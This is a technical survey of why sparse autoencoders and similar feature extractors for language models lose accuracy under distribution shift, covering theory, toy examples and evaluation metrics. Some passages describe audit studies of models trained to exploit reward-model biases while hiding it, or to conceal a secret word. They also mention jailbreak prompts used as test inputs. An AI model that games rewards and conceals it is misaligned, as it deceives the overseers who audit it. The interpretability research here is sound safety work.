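# Distribution shift and the loss of quality in sparse autoencoders and other amortised feature extractors for language models

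## What these feature extractors do and how their inputs can change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of features, many of which people can read as concepts, such as Korean history or a question about explosives. Researchers train an SAE once, without labels, on a large body of text, then apply it to whatever text they want to study. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was trained on and the data people use it on. Under such a shift, an SAE's features can become less accurate, so a feature named after a concept may stay at zero when the concept is present, or respond to something else. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the encoder (the part of the SAE that reads the model's internal state), the dictionary (the set of directions from which the SAE rebuilds that state),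 or the training text.

### Activations, concepts and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A single entry of that vector seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers use featurisers, which map activations to new coordinates meant to correspond to concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both supervised tools and unsupervised ones, which are trained without concept labels. The usual supervised tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, or on the output of another featuriser, to detect one concept.

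Most of this work assumes that activations are roughly linear in concepts:

y ≈ Wz

Here y is the activation, z lists how strongly each concept is present, and W is a matrix whose columns are directions, one per concept. The activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. If there are more concepts than the activation has dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. W then has more columns than rows, and infinitely many lists z give the same y. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, a model can store its concepts linearly even though no linear formula can read them back out.

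Recovery is still possible if activations are sparse, meaning that only a few concepts are active on any one token. For a million concepts with a hundred active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear methods and far too few for the linear ones. (Both figures set an unknown constant in the theory to one, so the distance between them means more than either number.)

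### Solving for the code, or predicting it

Sparse coding, the older approach, solves an optimisation problem for each activation. It looks for the vector h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The vector h is the code, an estimate of the unknown z. Wh is the activation reconstructed from the code, so the first term measures reconstruction error. The penalty ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of h, and λ is a positive number, chosen by the researcher, that sets the weight of this penalty. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction. The true W of a real language model is unknown, so W here stands for a learned estimate of it, called the dictionary.

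A toy example shows what the second term does. Suppose three concepts in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The third concept at strength 1 reconstructs the activation exactly, and so do the other two together at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the single concept and 1.4λ for the pair, so it favours the single concept.

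Algorithms such as ISTA and its faster variant FISTA find the minimum in small steps. They start from h = 0 and compute the remainder y − Wh, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain. They raise the entries of h whose directions match the remainder, pull every entry a little towards zero, and repeat until h stops changing. Each round recomputes the remainder, so once one concept accounts for part of the activation, the algorithm raises the entries for overlapping concepts less. This is per-sample inference, a slow method that solves the problem afresh for each activation, given the dictionary.

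An SAE replaces the loop with a single formula:

h = σ(W_enc y + b)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets (biases), and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In a ReLU SAE, σ zeroes negative entries. In a JumpReLU SAE, it zeroes entries below a learned threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged, and in a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest entries. Each coordinate of h is a latent, and researchers often label a latent with the concept it seems to detect. A linear decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec h + b_dec, where the columns of W_dec are the dictionary, one direction per latent. The standard recipe, set out in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), trains the encoder and decoder together to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code. The codes are long, with between 16,384 and 262,144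 latents in the public SAEs that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 1,152 numbers per activation.

This is called amortised inference because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over many later uses. After training, each new activation needs only one pass through the encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, describes how the encoder avoids repeated optimisation but may return a worse code. The amortisation gap is the difference in accuracy between the encoder's code and the code that per-sample inference would find.

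The encoder is fast, but its accuracy depends on the training data. In the toy case, suppose the rows of W_enc equal the three directions. The activation (0.6, 0.8) then gives readings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only the last is correct. A bias of −0.8 on the second latent removes its false reading, but it also turns that latent off when the second concept occurs alone at strength 0.7, an input that sparse coding with a small λ decodes well. Whether −0.8 is a good bias depends on how often each kind of activation occurs, and training fits the bias only to the frequencies in the training text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore expect a small gap on familiar data and a wider one when concepts combine in new ways.

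Per-sample inference still depends on training data, because it needs a dictionary, and for a real language model that dictionary is learned from a finite body of text. If the dictionary's directions are wrong, even a perfect solver will only find the best code for the wrong dictionary. Much of the dispute over what causes the loss of quality is about how much of it comes from the dictionary.

### Which tools are amortised and unsupervised

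ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are amortised feature extractors, and so are transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because a language model's MLP sublayers (blocks of neurons between its attention steps) make it hard to trace a computation from feature to feature. A transcoder has the same kind of one-pass encoder as an SAE, but its decoder predicts the sublayer's output instead of reconstructing the input.

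Some methods keep part of the optimisation. LISTA (learned ISTA) turns a fixed number of ISTA iterations for a given dictionary into network layers with trained weights. Hybrid methods run the SAE's encoder first and then refine the resulting code with FISTA.

Predictive concept decoders are trained first without labels and then with them. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its encoder keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts for each token of a short passage of web text, and a second language model, the decoder, uses those concepts to predict how the passage continues. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on labelled questions about what Llama assumes about its user. They tested the result on inputs other than web text: prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions (jailbreaks),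 hidden hints, and activations to which they had added a concept's direction by hand. On jailbreaks that wrap the request in a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful content half the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another type of jailbreak, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when they removed the encoder and gave the decoder the whole activation, although it had never trained on such input. The 16 concepts therefore probably left out something important in the activation. None of these tests has a counterpart on ordinary web text, so they do not measure how much accuracy was lost because the text changed.

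Natural language autoencoders encode activations in English instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description. Both first train on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For the autoencoders built on Claude models, about 95% of the training text was like ordinary pretraining text, and the rest came from transcripts used in the later training of earlier Claude models. These tools are amortised in that their weights stay fixed after training, so they depend on their training data as other amortised extractors do. They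 are slower, however, because the verbaliser writes around 500 tokens per activation.

Their developers reported good transfer to fine-tuned versions of a model (versions that have had further training) but added that they had not studied it carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) has since studied it for four released autoencoders. The paper scores reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation. On light fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma 3 models, the score held steady or rose, apart from small dips on some Gemma prompts. On copies of Llama-3.3-70B trained to conceal a secret word, it fell by between 0.24 and 0.39 for prompts about the secret. The autoencoder was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more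 than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. How far fine-tuning moved the activations explains only part of these differences, since Gemma-3-27B's activations also moved a good deal but its score fell by an average of only 0.045.

Reconstruction is also an imperfect guide to how useful the descriptions are. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the same four verbalisers, unchanged, to models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Where the text was identical for all three words, the descriptions named a wrong one at no more than 2.8% of positions, so the information must have come from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders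 on web pages and tested them on blog posts, books from 1700 to 1920 and essays by learners of English. Qwen3-8B, the model under study, was nearly always better at guessing a writer's age group, period or native language from the descriptions than from the text. But the score for historical period peaked early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

### Four ways the input can change

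The clearest change in inputs is a new kind of text. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, applied a feature extractor trained on modern web pages to books up to three centuries old.

An increase in context length is easier to overlook. An activation depends on its own token and every token before it, so the same word can give a different activation at position 2,000 than at position 50. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a released SAE for the small model Pythia-160M on chunks of 128 and 512 tokens and on contexts of 2,049. The longest contexts contain texts joined with end-of-text markers. Because these markers introduce a second change besides length, the paper also computes the error with them left out.

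A co-occurrence shift changes which concepts appear together, though each is familiar by itself. In the smallest example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. In training, anything that tracks concept 2 is a reasonable substitute for concept 1, and the substitution incurs no penalty until the test.

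In the last kind of shift, the text stays the same and the language model changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and analyses the results with SAEs trained on the original model. The paper argues that because the SAEs are frozen, any change in the latents must reflect a real change in the model. The model has certainly changed, but a frozen encoder can also respond wrongly to a kind of activation absent from its training, so a latent that switches on after fine-tuning need not mean that its concept is now present. Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights so that it takes less compute to run, raises the same difficulty.

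Altered models differ from the other three cases in a way that matters for repair. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the standard machine learning definitions of covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and semantic shift, a change in how labels relate to inputs. New text, longer contexts and new combinations are covariate shifts, because the language model is the same and W doesn't change. Fine-tuning can change the directions in W, and the old dictionary is then out of date however well one solves for the code.

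### Featuriser shift and probe shift

All four of these are examples of featuriser shift, a difference between the data used to train the featuriser and the data people apply it to. Researchers who want to detect a labelled concept usually fit a probe on the latents of a finished SAE, and the probe has its own training data. Many published results instead concern probe shift, a difference between the labelled data used to pick or weight the latents and the data used to test the resulting classifier.

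Probe shift and featuriser shift can each happen without the other. Suppose an SAE's training text contains many film reviews and product reviews. A sentiment probe fitted on film reviews and tested on product reviews undergoes only probe shift. The probe may fail because it put weight on latents for cinema, even if all the latents are accurate. If the probe's training and test examples instead both come from a language that is almost absent from the SAE's training text, only featuriser shift occurs. This is harder to notice, because the probe can learn weights that suit the inaccurate latents and still score well.

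To tell which kind of shift a result reflects, we need to know what text the SAE was trained on as well as what text the probe was trained on. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that probes on SAE latents do worse on out-of-distribution data than probes on raw activations, and suggests that SAE training may encourage shortcuts. That may be right, but "out-of-distribution" in a probing test normally describes the labelled data, so the result is evidence of probe shift until someone shows that the test text was also unfamiliar to the SAE. Mueller and colleagues use a cleaner design, holding the language model fixed and varying how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, are correlated in the featuriser's training data.

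In the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, both shifts occur at once because the held-out combinations are missing from the training data of both the SAE and the probe. Their accuracy figures therefore reflect the combined effect. They also report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the true concepts and their best-matching latents, where 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. MCC is the better measure of what happened to the featuriser because it involves no classifier. They note that their tests on real language models are in-distribution, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

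### Why the training data matters to an evaluator

People who check a model for safety mostly need a featuriser for unusual cases, such as jailbreaks, concealed objectives, and conversations in which the model has inferred that it is being tested. These cases are rare in training data, and SAE training minimises average error, so common patterns have the most influence on what the SAE learns. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that reconstruction error falls as a sequence of tokens becomes more common.

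Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this problem in an audit exercise. Researchers had trained the audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An SAE trained on generic text gave the auditors latents for single symptoms, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. The output of a natural language autoencoder trained on generic text did mention that idea, but this autoencoder had an advantage because it was initialised from the audited model, which had been trained on the documents describing the biases.

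## Why a fixed encoder makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that an encoder that makes one pass over an activation must get some inputs wrong when concepts overlap. Which inputs a real SAE gets wrong, and how many, depends on the data. Training tends to leave the errors on inputs that are rare or absent in the training text, so errors become more common when the text changes.

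### When an activation has only one sparse code

Looking for the concepts behind an activation makes sense only if a single sparse code fits it. Suppose two different codes h and h′, each with at most k active concepts, give the same activation. Then Wh = Wh′, so W(h − h′) = 0, where h − h′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when W maps no non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries to zero.

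The restricted isometry property is a stronger form of this condition. A dictionary W has the property at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every h with at most s non-zero entries. In words, W roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. At order 2k, any δ below 1 makes k-sparse codes unique, which is how Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the property. If δ is also below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, minimising the ℓ₁ penalty finds the right code and tolerates a limited amount of noise. This is a classical result, which Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, takes as a starting point.

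A random W has the property with high probability once activations have about k ln(m/k) dimensions, where m is the number of concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active, that is 100 × ln(10,000), or the earlier figure of about 920. A linear reader, which computes each concept's strength as a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries, needs about (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) dimensions, or the earlier 20,000. The k² appears because small overlaps add up. With k concepts active, a linear reader is accurate only if each overlap is at most about 1/k, and keeping a million directions that close to perpendicular takes many more dimensions.

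### Four concepts in three dimensions

A small example shows what goes wrong in a single pass. Activations have three entries, and four concepts have these directions:

d1 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), d2 = (1, 0, 0), d3 = (0, 1, 0), d4 = (0, 0, 1)

At most two concepts are active at once, each at strength 1. The encoder has one unit per concept. Each unit takes the dot product of the activation with its concept's direction and fires if the result is above 0.8. If each training example contains only one concept, the encoder makes no errors on them, because the dot product is 1.0 for the active concept's unit and at most 0.71 for any other.

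When concepts 2 and 3 appear together for the first time, the activation is (1, 1, 0), and the unit for concept 1 reads 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. That is also its reading for concept 1 alone, so it fires even though concept 1 is absent. On the pairs d2 + d4 and d3 + d4 it reads 1.21, so a threshold high enough to prevent these errors would also make the unit miss concept 1 when it appears alone.

Different weights would not help either. A one-layer unit computes w·y + b and fires when the result is positive. Whatever w and b are, the result for a weighted average of inputs is the same weighted average of their results. And d1 is a weighted average of inputs that lack concept 1:

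d1 = 0.293(d2 + d3) + 0.207(d2 + d4) + 0.207(d3 + d4) + 0.293 d4

The weights sum to 1. If the unit is inactive on all four of these inputs, it must also be inactive on d1. Any unit that detects concept 1 therefore fires falsely on at least one of the four.

The training data affect which one. Suppose the data contain each concept on its own and every pair except d2 + d4. A unit with weights (1, 0, 1) and a threshold of 1.1 then makes no errors in training. Its only error is on the missing pair, so an evaluator who tested it on fresh data of the same kind would find no errors either. The table compares both units with per-sample inference.

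| Input | Concept 1 present? | Reading with weights d1 (fires above 0.8) | Reading with weights (1, 0, 1) (fires above 1.1) | Strength of concept 1 from per-sample inference, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| d2 | no | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| d3 | no | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| d4 | no | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| d1 + d2 | yes | 1.50 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| d1 + d3 | yes | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
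| d1 + d4 | yes | 1.71 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| d2 + d3 | no | 1.00 (false) | 1.00 | 0 |
| d2 + d4 | no | 1.21 (false) | 2.00 (false) | 0.01 |
| d3 + d4 | no | 1.21 (false) | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The averaging argument applies to ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, where each latent depends only on its own reading, but it does not directly apply to TopK encoders, where a latent's activation also depends on how its reading compares with those of the other latents.

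### One FISTA update at a time

Per-sample inference gets every row of the table right because it corrects for overlaps. The version of FISTA that allows only non-negative strengths repeats two steps:

h_new = max(0, v + ηWᵀ(y − Wv) − ηλ)

v_new = h_new + β(h_new − h_old)

Here v is the current guess, which starts at zero, y − Wv is the remainder, and multiplying by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every concept's direction. The step size η is 0.5 for this dictionary. The term −ηλ is the pull towards zero, and the maximum removes negative strengths. The second line pushes the guess a little further the way it last moved, with β starting at zero and growing towards 1. (ISTA is the same algorithm with β fixed at zero.)

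For the earlier pair d2 + d3, with λ = 0.01, v is zero in the first update, so the formula reduces to max(0, ηWᵀy − ηλ). This has the same form as a ReLU SAE's encoder and produces the same error, giving concepts 1, 2 and 3 all a strength of 0.495. An SAE's encoder performs only this one step, though with learned weights.

The second update starts from the remainder, (0.26, 0.26, −0.35). The last entry is negative because concept 1 points partly along the third axis and the activation does not. The remainder's dot product with d1 is only 0.01, so the strength of concept 1 stays at 0.495 while those of concepts 2 and 3 rise to 0.619. In the third update, concept 1 falls to 0.416 and the other two reach 0.698. The strengths settle at 0 for concept 1 and 0.99 for concepts 2 and 3.

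This example depends on strengths being non-negative. Four directions in three dimensions can't have restricted isometry at order 4. If strengths could be negative, d1 − 0.5 d2 would give the same activation as 0.5 d3 + 0.707 d4. With non-negative strengths, no two different codes of at most two concepts give the same activation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires non-negative strengths in its definition of linear representation, and ReLU SAEs have them too.

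### What the theorems prove

The same problem occurs in higher dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved the k² lower bound for linear readers and extended it to units that only have to decide whether a concept is present. Adding a bias and any increasing activation function leaves the bound essentially unchanged. For the proof, they analysed the table of dot products between every unit's weights and every concept's direction. With too few dimensions, the off-diagonal entries can't all be small, and some unit receives interference above 1/k from each of k different concepts, all with the same sign. When those concepts occur together, their combined effect can outweigh that of the unit's own concept.

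O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a related result about the SAE itself. They assume that activations are exactly linear in m concepts, that any combination of up to k concepts can occur, with k at least 2, and that W satisfies restricted isometry. They also assume that the number of dimensions, n, is at least k log(m/k) but less than m. Under these conditions, sparse inference can recover the code, up to the signs of its entries. An SAE with a one-pass ReLU-type encoder (which they call linear-nonlinear) can't do so for every input, so its amortisation gap is above zero.

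The proof assumes a perfect encoder and reaches a contradiction. The encoder receives m inputs, each containing a different concept, and its readings before the ReLU form a table with one row per input. The table has rank at most n, because every reading is a linear function of only n numbers. In each row, the entry for the concept that is present must equal its true strength, and every other entry must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it. When concepts 1 and 2 appear together, linearity means that the reading for concept 1 is its true strength plus concept 2's contribution to that unit. This sum must equal the true strength, so concept 2's contribution must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. The table therefore has rank m, which contradicts the limit of n because m is greater than n.

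This standard is strict, since a strength of 0.99 instead of 1 counts as a failure. Garg and colleagues' result is closer to what evaluators care about, because it concerns only whether a concept is present. Both results are worst-case statements about all combinations of k concepts and don't involve training data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of success for one-pass encoders do not contradict theirs, because those proofs assume random codes and weights that start near the true dictionary, and guarantee the right answer only with high probability.

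### Comparing encoders on familiar data

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 concepts active at a time. They compared the SAE with sparse coding and with an MLP encoder, which has at least one more layer than the SAE's. When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, the widest MLP's MCC was about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active. When they supplied the true dictionary and trained only the encoder, the MLP's MCC was nearly 10% higher, and optimising the SAE's codes separately for each input did best.

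In the realistic case, where each method must also learn the dictionary, sparse coding's MCC was more than 10% above the others'. But optimising codes over the SAE's learned dictionary did about as well as using the SAE's encoder. The extra computation therefore helped when the dictionary was right but did little when it was wrong, which is a first sign that the encoder may not be the main problem. Sparse coding still led, by a smaller margin, when some concepts were much more common than others, as they are in real text.

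Results on real activations are harder to interpret because nobody knows the model's true codes, so the figures below don't measure the amortisation gap itself. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE, an MLP encoder and a per-sample method on GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text and 16,896 latents. The MLP had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each of 500 latents per method, and O'Neill and colleagues tested how well a second copy could use the description to predict when the latent fires. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the per-sample method. The per-sample method also had the highest reconstruction error, 0.070, but it used only about 19 active latents per token, compared with the SAE's 36. O'Neill and colleagues think they trained the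 per-sample method poorly.

All these experiments tested the encoders on the kind of data they were trained on. The results support the claim that one-pass encoders lose accuracy, but don't show whether the loss grows on unfamiliar inputs.

### How correlated concepts become cues

A fixed encoder is likely to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs because real concepts occur in groups. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test suite for SAEs, includes correlated concepts because concepts that appear together in data tend to be active together in a network. Training then rewards the substitution described earlier, which uses one concept as evidence for another.

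Language models may store concepts in a way that encourages these errors. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. With few dimensions, or with a penalty on large weights, the autoencoders gave related words similar directions instead of spreading all the directions as far apart as possible, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The reading for a word is then its own contribution plus contributions from the words that usually accompany it. In the purely linear case, a word's own contribution averages the number of dimensions divided by the number of words, which is a tenth for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

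When features that usually occur together have overlapping directions, the overlap improves accuracy as long as those features do occur together. Prieto and colleagues note that the interference no longer lines up with the signal when correlations in the test data differ from those in training. In Vompa's example, "Christmas in July", the reading for Christmas is lower than usual because December is not there to add to it. Per-sample inference with the right dictionary can still separate the two directions if they are not too close together.

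No method can separate two concepts from training data in which they always change together. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) study differences between pairs of texts and prove that their method can recover the concepts that vary. The proof allows concepts to be correlated, but it requires that for any two of them, some pairs of texts change one and not the other. Without such pairs, the data do not determine a separate direction for each concept. The learned dictionary is then wrong, and solving for each input's code directly instead of using the encoder does not correct it.

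### Hedging and absorption

Feature hedging, a known fault of SAEs, shows how correlations from the training text end up in individual latents. It occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied it with two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with a single latent. When the concepts were independent, the latent learned concept 1 correctly. But when concept 2 occurred only alongside concept 1, in a fifth of concept 1's appearances, the latent also contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1, in both the encoder and the decoder.

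The latent mixes the two concepts because training minimises squared error. When the latent fires, the average activation is d1 + 0.2 d2, so a direction that includes some of d2 reconstructs better on average than d1 alone. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because concept 2 never occurred without concept 1, so including it did not make the latent fire more often. On new text where concept 2 appears alone, this latent partly fires, wrongly indicating concept 1. When the concepts tended not to occur together in training, the latent contained a negative amount of concept 2, so it fires less strongly on new text where both appear.

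An SAE with two latents learned both concepts correctly, so correlation alone does not cause hedging. But language models probably have more concepts than any SAE has latents. Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents, training further, and measuring how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. The movement shrank as the SAEs got wider, but it still exceeded chance at 65,536 latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds similar mixing in synthetic data when an SAE has too few latents active at once. With 11 concepts active on average, an SAE limited to 11 active latents learned the true concepts, but every latent mixed concepts in an SAE limited to 5.

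The sparsity penalty can also cause feature absorption, which involves a general concept and a more specific one. Suppose one latent detects US cities and another detects Detroit. Both should fire on a token about Detroit. But if the Detroit latent's decoder includes the US-city direction, the general latent can stay silent, which lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. The general latent then has exceptions that aren't in its label. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in released SAEs for Gemma 2, using latents that detect a word's first letter, and found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. Widening an SAE to reduce hedging can therefore increase absorption.

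*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a related saving pays off. In its model, an SAE can represent k active members of a family, such as apple and pear, by the family's shared direction alone. It then loses the details that distinguish them. If each detail has size α, the loss adds kα² to the squared error, while using one latent in place of k saves (k − 1)λ in penalty. The shared direction is cheaper once λ is above α²k/(k − 1). (The paper calls this absorption too, although here the specific concepts disappear and in the Detroit case the general one does.)

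Absorption also causes errors on familiar text, but a change in the kind of text can make them much more frequent. A latent that activates on every US city except Detroit and New York misses few mentions of US cities on general web pages, but it could miss most of them in a Detroit newspaper.

### Do the premises hold for language models?

The argument assumes that activations are linear in concepts, that few concepts are active at once, and that each concept keeps the same direction across different kinds of text. A good deal of evidence supports linearity, but the theorems assume it without proving it. The months of the year are a known complication, because language models represent them in a circle. Vompa argues in reply that a particular month is still a single point on the circle, which a sparse code can represent. If some concepts are curved in a way that a few directions can't capture,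 there is no true code to recover, and the amortisation gap as O'Neill and colleagues define it has no clear meaning for those concepts.

With a million concepts and 4,096 dimensions, and with unknown constants again set to one, the two dimension formulas give limits of about 38 active concepts for linear readers and 545 for nonlinear methods. Below the lower limit, the theory does not rule out an error-free linear reader. Above the upper limit, activations do not determine a unique code, so per-sample inference fails too. Per-sample inference has a theoretical advantage only between the two limits, and nobody knows how many concepts are active in a real activation.

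Like SAEs, sparse coding penalises each token's code separately, which amounts to treating the concepts at neighbouring tokens as independent. Mencattini and colleagues show that the corresponding assumption is false for image models, where neighbouring patches help to predict each other's activations, and they cite a similar criticism for language. To the extent that this criticism is right, sparse coding makes the same mistake as SAEs, even though it solves for each token's code afresh.

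The premise that concept directions stay the same across domains is the least tested, because the theorems and the synthetic experiments all keep W fixed. If a concept's direction turned by 30 degrees between web pages and medical notes, its dot product with the old direction would fall to 0.87 of its former value, leaving a component half as long as the original direction for other latents to reconstruct. These errors would come from the dictionary, so distinguishing them from encoder errors requires experiments that swap the encoder and the dictionary separately.

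### Why the theory does not give the size of the gap

A worst-case theorem shows that the encoder fails on some inputs, but not how often those inputs occur. Vompa calculates what happens for a typical input, assuming random directions and a set of active concepts chosen independently of them. The number of dimensions that a linear reader needs then grows with k, the number of active concepts, rather than k². This slower growth favours SAEs, but the required number can still be large. For a million concepts with 100 active, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for a 99% chance that every error is below half of full strength, without noise. With 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees the same accuracy for only about 26 active concepts. The formula is conservative, so a linear reader may do better. Correlated directions like those that Prieto and colleagues found could further improve its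 accuracy on familiar combinations of concepts but reduce it on new ones.

The gap may be small for the concepts that matter most. Each neuron in a language model's next layer takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity, much as an SAE's latent does. A concept that the next layer uses should therefore be readable in one pass, at least on the kind of text the model was built for. Early SAE researchers preferred simple encoders partly because a more powerful one might find features that the model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this preference too restrictive, since activations result from many layers of computation. Vompa adds that transformers can decode iteratively over several layers, though how far real models do so is unknown.

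Distribution shift does not always increase errors. An encoder trained on dense combinations of concepts may make fewer errors on text where fewer concepts are active at once, because there is less interference. The theory predicts more errors on combinations that are both unfamiliar and hard to separate.

Vompa's tests on real activations suggest that the benefit of refining codes over several rounds depends on the model and the algorithm. The tests compared a one-pass TopK SAE with two kinds of SAE that refine their codes this way. When Qwen3-4B predicted text from the one-pass SAE's reconstructions, its loss rose by 0.100. The loss rose by 0.132 with 16 rounds of a method that adjusts all latents together, but by only 0.041 with 32 rounds of a method that adds one latent at a time. On the image model CLIP, both methods beat the one-pass SAE. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so these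 differences combine the effects of the encoder and the dictionary.

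## Measuring reconstruction on the data that matters

Because theory does not give the size of the gap, an evaluator has to measure how well an SAE performs on the target data (the text, task or model that the evaluation is about). Reconstruction is the natural first test because it needs no labels. The evaluator runs the language model on a sample of target data, passes the activations through the SAE and checks how closely the decoder rebuilds them. If reconstruction is much worse than on data like the SAE's training data, the latents are suspect too, though they may be wrong even when reconstruction is good.

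### Three measurements and what they miss

Unexplained variance compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary in the first place:

unexplained variance = Var(y − ŷ) / Var(y)

Here ŷ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation y, and Var is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. This error is 1 minus the variance explained, the score used earlier for natural language autoencoders, so lower is better. Some papers use a different denominator. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of the activations without first subtracting their average, which can make the same SAE look much better. Hypothetically, if the squared length of the average activation were three times the variance, an error of 0.20 would become 0.05.

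The choice of tokens also matters, because a few activations, such as the one at the start of a text, can be far larger than the rest. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs, leave out start, end and padding tokens. Qwen Scope leaves out unusually large activations but does not specify the cut-off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tries three. The paper also reports a second version of unexplained variance, which is 5.6% higher than the usual one for four SAEs at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B and 24.6% higher for two SAEs at layer 12. Since the ratio between the two versions hardly varies between SAEs at the same layer, the usual version probably includes variance that all of them reconstruct almost perfectly, about a fifth of the total at layer 12. An SAE would score better on target data with more of this variance, even if it reconstructed everything else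 no better.

The rise in loss measures how much the reconstruction error disturbs the language model. Loss here is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The evaluator replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the model finish its computation, and subtracts the original loss from the new one. Some papers convert the result to a percentage. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, a study of SAEs for medical text, use

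loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after replacing the layer's activations with zeros. Zeros do so much damage that a mediocre SAE can score well. In one test on chat text, an SAE for the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat recovered 95% of the loss, but the loss still rose by 0.50. A rise of that size means that the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token fell by about 40%.

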